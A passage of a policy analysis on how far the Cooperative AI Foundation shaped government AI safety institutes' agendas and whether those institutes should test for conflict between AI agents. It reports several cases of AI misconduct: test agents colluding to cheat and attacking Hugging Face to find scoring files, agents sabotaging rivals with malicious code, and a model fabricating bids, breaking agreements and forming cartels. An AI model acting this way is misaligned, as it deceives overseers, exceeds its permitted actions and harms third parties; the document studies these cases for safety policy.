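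| A changed agenda | Plausible for the EU code; no evidence for UK AISI or CAISI | UK AISI's agenda would probably read the same |
| An adopted test | No evidence | No difference |

### The British grants call

UK AISI's call for systemic safety research, which opened in October 2024, is the earliest institute document with a clear connection to the foundation. In it, the institute used the label "cooperative AI" and referred applicants to "Foxabott et al. 2024" for theoretical work on collusion.

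This is apparently a misspelled reference to Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, who presented *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* at a workshop in December 2023. The paper gives a general mathematical definition of collusion for settings where several learning agents act over time and each sees only part of the environment. It also examines ways to change the rules so that agents collude less. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, is the last of its five authors.

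The call cites "Chan et al. 2024" on identifying and monitoring agents. This is very likely *Visibility into AI Agents*, which discusses the same three measures as the call: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Hammond was one of Alan Chan's co-authors on that paper, and Chan is the second author of the foundation's big report on multi-agent risks.

It would be easy to conclude that the report inspired the call, but the dates rule this out.

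| Date | Conflict-focused groups | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Hammond and others present the collusion paper | |
| May 2024 | | Britain announces its systemic safety grants |
| September 2024 | The foundation publishes notes on governing interacting agents | |
| October 2024 | | UK AISI opens the call for proposals |
| During 2024 | The foundation shows a shortened draft of its report to the EU code's drafters | |
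| February 2025 | The foundation publishes the report | |
| May 2025 | | UK AISI publishes its research agenda |
| July 2025 | | The EU publishes its code; UK AISI launches the Alignment Project |
| January 2026 | | CAISI asks the public about multi-agent security |
| May 2026 | | Singapore adds miscoordination, conflict and collusion to its framework |
| September 2026 | The foundation and the Brookings Institution call for tests of conflict | |

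The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* announcement is dated 19 February 2025, four months after the call opened. A draft existed in 2024, so UK AISI's staff could have seen it, but there is no record that they did. The two older papers are enough to explain the references even if they didn't.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), which appeared a month before the call, is a better candidate. It summarises discussions at a retreat in California that June, where researchers asked for IDs for AI agents and for tests that put several agents together. Both ideas resemble parts of the call, but the retreat and the call probably drew on the same research. For agent IDs, UK AISI's staff cited a paper by Chan and colleagues that came out several months before the retreat.

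The dates don't rule out Hammond having influenced UK AISI, whose staff had evidently come across his work. They may have got the term "cooperative AI" from him or the foundation, though it had been in use since 2020. However, his collusion paper is about agents that cooperate when they shouldn't. Any influence it had on UK AISI would have been towards a focus on collusion, which remained a concern in the institute's research agenda the following May. That agenda left out conflict, but it appeared only 11 weeks after the foundation's report, which may have come too late to change much of it.

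UK AISI cited the report itself a few months later, as suggested reading in its guidance for applicants to the Alignment Project, but this is only minor evidence of influence.

### The EU code

The Cooperative AI Foundation's best claim to have changed an official document concerns the EU code. According to its trustees' report, it joined the consultation in 2024, presented the shortened draft, and was given a place in the working groups on classifying and reducing risks. The foundation also reports that later versions of the code included "a majority" of the material on multi-agent risks that it proposed adding to the list of risks.

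This is much better evidence than a shared phrase, because the foundation took part in the drafting and describes a change that followed. The final code appears to mention conflict, which fits the foundation's account well. The European Commission's AI Office belongs to the International Network, so the foundation may have affected the rules that a member body applies.

But the foundation is judging its own success. It doesn't list its additions in the report, so "a majority" might mean that the drafters accepted the passages on collusion and dropped some on conflict. Its other accounts are more modest. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, wrote only that the foundation had "engaged productively" with the consultation and argued for including multi-agent risks. Other participants might have asked for the same changes. Settling the matter would require comparing the drafts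 from before and after the foundation's comments and looking for the same suggestions in other people's submissions.

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025), written by two of the foundation's staff, called the code the first governance framework to acknowledge such risks. It also said that safety institutes were "starting to develop" ways to evaluate interactions between agents, but named no particular test. The International Network's joint exercise, published a month earlier, hadn't included a test of interactions between agents with different principals.

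### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's officials had probably read the foundation's report, or something based on it, when they listed miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three failures. A security engineer would be more likely to divide the subject into attacks, leaks and cascading faults, and an economist might not use the word "collusion" for two programs that hide messages from their overseer.

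The officials may have learned of the categories indirectly, through the Gradient Institute's 2025 report, and it isn't clear that the foundation had any contact with them. The officials also don't work for Singapore's safety institute.

The Gradient Institute is a useful comparison because its influence is well documented. Gradient authors are named on the Australian institute's first publication. Gradient also lists three testing exercises with the International Network among its achievements and claims to have shaped 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry, though "shaped" is vague. The foundation has nothing comparable at UK AISI or CAISI. Despite Gradient's access, its own list of failures does not include conflict.

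### People and money

In September 2026 the foundation appointed its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked for two years on UK AISI's strategy. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) states that she "played a central role in developing AISI's priorities". This is the closest known personal link between the two organisations, but she went from the institute to the foundation, and too late for the move to explain anything described so far. If anything, her earlier role counts slightly against the idea that the foundation shaped UK AISI's agenda, since somebody sympathetic enough to lead the foundation later was working on the institute's strategy when it published an agenda that left conflict out. Her appointment does give the foundation detailed knowledge of how UK AISI chooses its priorities.

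The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is a less direct link. Its president, Dafoe, chaired the foundation's board until May 2025, and some GovAI alumni joined UK AISI that year, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). But GovAI works on many subjects, and its alumni may have no interest in how agents bargain.

The two groups also seem to have had little role in the expert review that UK AISI coordinates. The civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) included GovAI and Gradient, but apparently neither the foundation nor CLR. People connected with the two groups could still have contributed in other ways.

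The Cooperative AI Foundation reported no income from government grants or contracts between 2022 and 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation*. Its partnership with ARIA came later. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists no safety institute among the partners. The call does show that ARIA, a public body, was willing to publicly support research on agents with different principals. But ARIA already had its own Scaling Trust programme, so the foundation is very unlikely to have introduced it to the subject.

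The foundation also funds research that could reach governments by another route. It gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 Swedish kronor to study how interactions between AI agents might threaten international security, partly to raise awareness among diplomats. Another grant, to Uppsala University, funds work on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others. Both projects address conflict more directly than anything the institutes have published. The grants suggest what the foundation wants governments to worry about, but there is no evidence yet that any institute has taken up this work.

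### Security and business at the American centre

The submissions couldn't have prompted CAISI's January 2026 questions about multi-agent systems, because they were replies to those questions. They may still inform CAISI's future evaluations and guidelines, according to the Federal Register (2026) notice. The foundation doesn't seem to have publicised a reply, although one may be in the public docket.

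CAISI heard about interacting agents from many other organizations. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) warned of failures that cascade through multi-agent systems. The Technology Policy Institute found that many companies wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity. They included Okta, which sells login systems, and GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and proposed a naming service for agents. Ericsson compared agents to "new insiders", meaning that a company should check what they do even inside its network.

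The foundation called for agent IDs in 2024, before NIST's project on agent identity, but NIST would almost certainly have worked on the subject anyway once businesses began giving agents passwords and budgets. NIST already had guidelines on digital identity, and respondents broadly agreed that it should build on them. Several of the companies also had products to sell.

The foundation has some contact with people who know the American system. Elham Tabassi, a former NIST official now at Brookings, contributed to its September 2026 memo on governing interacting agents but, like Goebelbecker, had already left the government.

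### Financial markets and the incidents of 2026

UK AISI's concern about market instability also has an obvious source outside the groups. Financial regulators have worried about interacting programs at least since the flash crash of 2010. In April 2025, a month before the institute published its agenda, the Bank of England warned that AI trading systems might amplify shocks or collude without their managers' knowledge. The British grants call cites no research when it mentions the risks of collusion and insider trading, which regulators have policed for decades.

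Still, the two explanations are hard to separate, because Hammond and colleagues also use the flash crash as an example, as do policy writers who cite them. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* draws on both the crash and the foundation's report, so an official who read it would see the regulators' example and the foundation's categories together.

The Hugging Face break-in and Mythos 5's attack, both in July 2026, came too late to explain most of the documents. By then the British agenda was more than a year old and Singapore had updated its framework. The incidents may explain why American agencies warned companies in October about "unauthorized coordination" between agents, since that is what had happened in July.

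Writing for the foundation, Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the foundation's 2025 report warned that groups of agents could have dangerous abilities or goals that no member has. The warning was correct, but that isn't evidence that anybody in government acted on it.

Anderson also describes an experiment by Anthropic that is much closer to conflict. The company put agents into a shared codebase and gave them different goals, such as converting the code into one programming language or another. The agents tried to stop each other and sometimes escalated to self-replicating malware. AI companies have their own reasons to study such behaviour, because they want to sell teams of agents that don't sabotage each other. So a company can arrive at something like a conflict evaluation without pressure from an institute. (Anthropic's chief executive,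 Dario Amodei, sat on the foundation's board until March 2025, but there is no sign that this had anything to do with the experiment.)

### Influence or parallel development

One could argue for the foundation's influence as follows. UK AISI's staff used the name of the foundation's field and cited two papers co-written by its research director when discussing interactions between agents. The foundation helped draft the EU code, which then appeared to mention conflict. Singapore's officials later used the foundation's three categories. Civil servants rarely record where they first heard an idea, so successful persuasion would leave roughly this kind of evidence. Some influence, such as a conversation at a retreat, may have left no evidence.

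The field is small, and the foundation's report has 44 authors, including many of the best-known researchers on interacting agents. An official who looks up almost anything on the subject will soon come across one of them, so a citation of their work is weak evidence that the foundation persuaded anyone. The institutes also had their own good reasons for most of what they took up. Collusion threatens the monitoring of AI systems, market instability worries regulators, and agent identity is an ordinary security problem.

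The best way to choose between these accounts is to check whether the institutes address conflict itself. Security experts, financial regulators and software companies would all have pushed the institutes towards work on collusion, instability or identity, but few of them had much reason to ask what happens when two loyal agents fail to reach a deal. That question is distinctive to the conflict-focused groups, so finding it in an official document is fairly good evidence that they, or someone who had read their work, had an influence. Conflict appears in Singapore's framework and apparently in the EU code, but not in UK AISI's research agenda or CAISI's published work.

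The foundation therefore probably changed the wording of the EU code and, more indirectly, of Singapore's framework. It gained a label and some citations at UK AISI. There is no evidence that it changed anything at CAISI.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's staff don't claim that any institute has adopted a test of conflict. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that current evaluations "fail to measure multi-agent capabilities or propensities". A week later, the foundation's *New Memo* announcement called for evaluations of how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict. The seminar that followed, the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), had the chair of a European standards committee on its panel but listed no speaker from UK AISI or CAISI. If either institute had built a conflict evaluation at the foundation's suggestion, the foundation would probably have mentioned it then.

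## Whether government institutes should test for conflict

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants somebody to test for conflict between agents, and no government institute has reported doing so. The case for giving the institutes this job rests on five premises:

1. Agents that serve different principals will interact on a large scale.
2. Conflicts between them could cause severe harm.
3. Tests of single agents don't predict those conflicts.
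4. Usable tests of conflict exist, or researchers could build them.
5. Government institutes are well placed to run them.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone could accept the first four and still think a central bank or an AI company should do the testing. But most of the disagreement is about how severe the harm could be, because the institutes exist to deal with severe risks and any new test takes staff away from existing ones.

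### Agents that already buy and sell

For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. The company gave each employee $100 and had Claude ask them what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting the employees again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

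Agents are also spreading among the public. OpenAI and Google have steadily added shopping features to ChatGPT and Gemini (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Moltbook, a social network for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents early on, according to *Agents of Chaos*.

A sceptic could answer that hardly any of this involves agents with opposed interests. A shopping assistant that reads a retailer's website isn't bargaining. Walmart's agents negotiate with human suppliers, and Moltbook's agents mostly post messages. Even in Anthropic's market, the traders were friendly colleagues and all the agents were versions of Claude.

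That is a fair description of the present, but tests take a long time to build. CAISI and Scale took twenty months to build their chemistry test. An institute that waited until companies' agents bargained with each other every day would publish its first results after those companies had settled on their models and protocols. The experiment with the employees' belongings suggests that the technology is ready, so this premise looks fairly safe.

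### How bad a conflict could be

Most failed bargains cost little; the median price in Anthropic's market was $12. If agents conducted 100 million small negotiations a year, with £5 to gain from each, and lost 16% of the possible gains, as the hospital and its supplier did in the earlier example, the total loss would be £80 million a year. That might interest a competition authority, but it would not threaten national security.

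People fail to reach deals too, often for the same reasons. The harm that AI adds is the harm from agents minus the harm from the people they replace, and it could be negative. If haggling takes almost no effort, agents may complete many sales that people wouldn't have bothered to negotiate.

The case for severe harm therefore depends on a few settings where a breakdown would be disastrous. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that interacting agents could draw two sides into escalating cyberattacks if people don't supervise the agents properly. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studied models in simulated nuclear crises and counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of them (27%). A failed threat is dangerous because the side that made it must either back down or carry it out. This could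 happen outside a simulation only if a government gave a model real authority over its weapons.

The conflict between Anthropic's agents over a shared codebase's programming language is closer to everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the three agents in each episode ran on the same model and didn't know about each other at first. They soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

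Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model. Most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out, or never ended at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave way. (The agent that favoured the language Rust had looked for a contest that Rust was likely to win.)

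This comes close to a conflict evaluation. The agents were working toward different winners, but all of them would have done better with a fair contest than with a server that nobody could use. A business in this position might lose an afternoon's work. The same behaviour on a power company's control systems could be much worse, though the company would presumably restrict its agents more tightly.

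The evidence that conflict between agents could cause severe harm consists of simulations and plausible scenarios. No publicly known disaster has come from agents of different principals failing to reach a deal. That doesn't rule out such harm, and much of the work on AI and biological weapons also concerns events that haven't happened. But pathogens can clearly kill large numbers of people, whereas severe harm from a deadlock depends on what people let the agents control.

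### What the market would fix

A company whose agent keeps walking away from good deals loses money, so it has a reason to complain to the developer or switch to another model. This is a persuasive argument against government involvement when the company is large, makes thousands of purchases and keeps good records.

The argument is less persuasive for individuals. Anthropic ran its staff market four times, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the runs, it secretly gave about half the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more on average when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Participants still rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in those two runs, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. If people don't notice that they got a worse deal, they are also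 unlikely to notice when agents fail to reach a good one.

The market may also favour the wrong agents, because an owner who looked only at profit would choose the agent that earned the most, however it behaved. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents run vending machine businesses and are scored on the money they have at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but scored lower. Its successor, Opus 5, then set a record in a competitive version, with an average final balance of $11,182. It made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored customers who were due refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

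Customers also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. If two electricity companies' agents can't agree on the price of emergency power, households that had no part in the negotiation could lose their supply. Competition will probably fix many routine failures that cost an agent's owner money, but it's much less likely to fix the severe failures that would justify a government test.

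### What tests of single agents miss

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in a system they all used to install software.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

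The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for files that would show how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. METR found that OpenAI hadn't set up this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

Some agents took charge of others, and one handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. More than 90% of the agents who had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers".

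An agent tested alone can't help peers, share discoveries or divide up an attack, and METR concluded that the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably couldn't have. Single-agent tests might still have given some warning. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A tester could discover that tendency by giving one agent an impossible task, but the test wouldn't show how quickly the behaviour would spread.

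METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of their inquiry and could remove confidential details. METR nonetheless stands by its main findings, and it had access to the messages themselves and to over a thousand transcripts.

The case doesn't show a tendency to conflict. The agents all worked for OpenAI and had much the same goal, so most of the clashes between them were miscoordination. One agent asked everyone to wait, then found that another had overwritten its work. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

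One project did give the agents mixed motives. They were trying to find out what happened during scoring, but an agent could gather this information only as it finished its own task. Trying might make it fail, so it would be taking a risk for the others' benefit. Several agents volunteered. The one that had first suggested the idea backed out minutes before its turn because it judged the risk to its own score too high. On the whole, though, these agents were more willing to make sacrifices for strangers than one might fear when testing for conflict.

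Anthropic's experiments are more relevant to conflict. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second, which would look merely impatient if a single agent did it. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Mythos 5 behaved very differently in two tests. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, where one agent worked alone, it tried to attack outsiders more often than any other model. In Anthropic's turf war, it nearly always made peace. Predicting the second result from the first would have been badly wrong, but the tests differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

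*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of interacting agents, warns against assuming that a failure in a group must come from the interaction, so testers need a comparison. For conflict, a model could first bargain with a simple program that follows fixed rules. If those results predicted how often the model deadlocked with other models, the institutes could test with the program instead and save a lot of money. Until somebody tries this, the premise is well supported for groups of agents in general but only moderately supported for conflict.

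### Tests that reward threats

Anthropic's turf war and the games described earlier show that researchers can build tests of conflict, though results from simple games may not carry over to real negotiations. A harder problem is that researchers lack tools to predict and measure how large groups of agents change, which is partly why Google DeepMind launched its June funding call. Yang and colleagues examined 44 existing tests and benchmarks and concluded that the field also needs comparable measures that help explain why a system failed.

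Tests for conflict could also do harm even if they work. In the quarrel over computer time, an agent that holds out against one that yields gets nearly everything, but no time is wasted, so the pair would get a perfect score on a test that measured only joint losses. A developer that trained a model to do well on this test might produce one that holds out for nearly everything, or one that yields to any agent that holds out.

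Something similar may already have happened in training. According to Anderson, when Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude began to threaten rivals and form cartels in the competitive version of Vending-Bench. Anthropic blamed the behavior on this training and some training for business tasks, and left both out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in that model, though it still sometimes fixed prices.

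Testers can reduce the problem by choosing opponents carefully. For example, an agent that bullies does well against one that yields, but it will deadlock every time against a copy of itself, and both will get nothing. Reporting how each pair divides the gains would also expose an agent that avoids conflict only by taking nearly all the gains or giving them all away.

They can also count threats separately, using the definition in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026). An agent makes a threat when it signals that it will worsen the other side's position unless the other side changes course. Aggressive language alone doesn't count, and a remark that the talks may fail counts only if the agent uses that possibility as leverage.

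Tests should also cover how agents respond to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies a way to make threats less harmful. An agent with a surrogate goal has learned to take a threat of something harmless as seriously as a threat to its principal's real interests. For example, it might care as much about a rival burning the rival's own money as about the rival attacking its principal. The rival could then threaten to burn its money instead, and if the talks failed, the principal would not be attacked. The study's scenarios, which include trade wars and online fraud, present an ordinary threat, a threat against the surrogate goal and a pointless threat. They also record how much the target would lose by giving in, because an agent that always gives in avoids conflict but may cost its principal a lot of money.

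Publishing the results could still teach people harmful tactics. In the nuclear simulations, Claude made 34 threats and GPT-5.2 made 241, but GPT-5.2's actions didn't match its threats. Anyone who reads that finding also learns that a model's threats would be more convincing if it acted on them. An institute could publish how often agents deadlocked and how much they lost, and share the details of their tactics privately with developers. The danger may be smaller in ordinary trade, since Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively in the staff market had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

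These are good reasons to design a test carefully, but they don't show that nobody can build one.

### Who should run the tests

When choosing which risks to study, staff at the AI Security Institute consider whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solutions. The table gives rough judgements of how these factors apply to four kinds of conflict.

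| Where agents meet | Could the harm be severe? | Do the most advanced models make it worse? | Who else could test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and small trades | Rarely | Probably not much | Retailers and competition authorities |
| Financial markets | Yes | Possibly | Central banks and financial regulators |
| Electricity and medical supplies | Yes | Possibly | Regulators of those industries |
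| Cyber operations and armed forces | Yes | Probably | Defence ministries |

Conflict between shopping agents is not severe enough for institutes to test, and financial markets have strong regulators of their own, some of which have already started work. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) will simulate a financial market in which language models manage portfolios, and will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules.

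The central banks worry that many firms will use similar models and therefore buy and sell the same things at the same time. They want to know what causes this, whether stress makes it worse and what might prevent it. They plan to produce a working simulation and a report, and the project was still under way when BIS last updated its page in June.

Project Logos could become a test of conflict. It isn't one now, because agents can all sell together without having failed to reach a bargain. In the earlier example, two investment funds each lost £3 million because both dumped their shares at once. The central banks could build that choice into their simulation and measure the loss. They understand markets better than an AI institute does and can act on what they find. They also have experience with this kind of model, as *Agent-based modeling at central banks* explains.

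UK AISI and CAISI can test a model before its release and warn regulators in every industry. A regulator will test only for its own industry, so a central bank won't test how agents negotiate over hospital supplies. If a new model tends to make reckless demands whatever it is negotiating over, each regulator might discover this separately, after companies in its industry have started using the model.

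Government institutes are also neutral between developers, who could each blame another's model for a deadlock. Anthropic's turf war involved only Claude models, and Anthropic expects that agents in real use won't all be Claude. A university could test different companies' released models against each other, but it would have more trouble getting unreleased ones and couldn't easily build a realistic test of agents that negotiate for armed forces.

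The factor about solutions is the hardest for conflict to meet, because many of the remedies are contracts, marketplace rules and technical standards, which the institutes don't control. They could still measure the problem and leave others to fix it, as they do when they find a weakness in a company's model. On balance, the institutes look well placed to test the few kinds of conflict that could be severe, but not to study haggling in general. CAISI would have to justify even tests for severe conflict under a mandate that names cyber, biological and chemical risks.

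### What the institutes would give up

The strongest practical argument against a conflict evaluation is that the same staff could be doing more urgent work. In spring 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute announced that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. That result gives a government reason to strengthen its defences now. It is less clear what a minister should do if an evaluation found that two models fail to agree on a price 30% of the time.

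Investigating groups of agents can also be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI in its six days at OpenAI, mostly because it had so much material to read. A simple conflict evaluation should cost far less. Ten models make 100 pairings, and 50 negotiations per pairing would total 5,000, or $25,000 if each negotiation cost $5. Staff would be the larger expense, since the engineers who can build realistic settings for two bargaining agents are likely to be the same ones who build simulated networks for cyber tests.

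The choice should depend, though, on the value of the next test. By May 2025, UK AISI already had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. It will always need new ones, because models become too capable for the old ones, but the first test of conflict might still teach its staff more than another test of hacking, since they know much less about conflict.

Experts' opinions don't settle whether institutes should test for conflict. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of research on AI reliability and security by multiplying experts' ratings of their importance and tractability. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests of dangerous capabilities, which supports the institutes' current priorities. Research on interactions between agents also consistently ranked highly. But that category includes collusion and cascading failures, so experts who favor it don't necessarily favor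 work on conflict.

How much the institutes should give up to test for conflict depends mainly on whether one believes that conflicts could be severe. Someone who expects agents to manage power supplies or cyber defences with little supervision will think the testing easily justifies assigning a few engineers, while someone who expects them to bargain over snowboards will think it doesn't justify even one. Better evidence about how often agents meet, or a better-designed game, wouldn't reduce this disagreement much.

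A small pilot might help UK AISI decide whether to test for conflict between agents, if it measured severity directly. The institute could have agents for two electricity companies negotiate over emergency power, using models from different developers, and record how often the talks collapse. It could then put human operators in charge, warn them when the agents reach deadlock, and see whether they can make a deal before the power fails. The institute should probably go back to its cyber tests if the operators nearly always succeed, but it would have a much better reason to move people from other work if they often fail.
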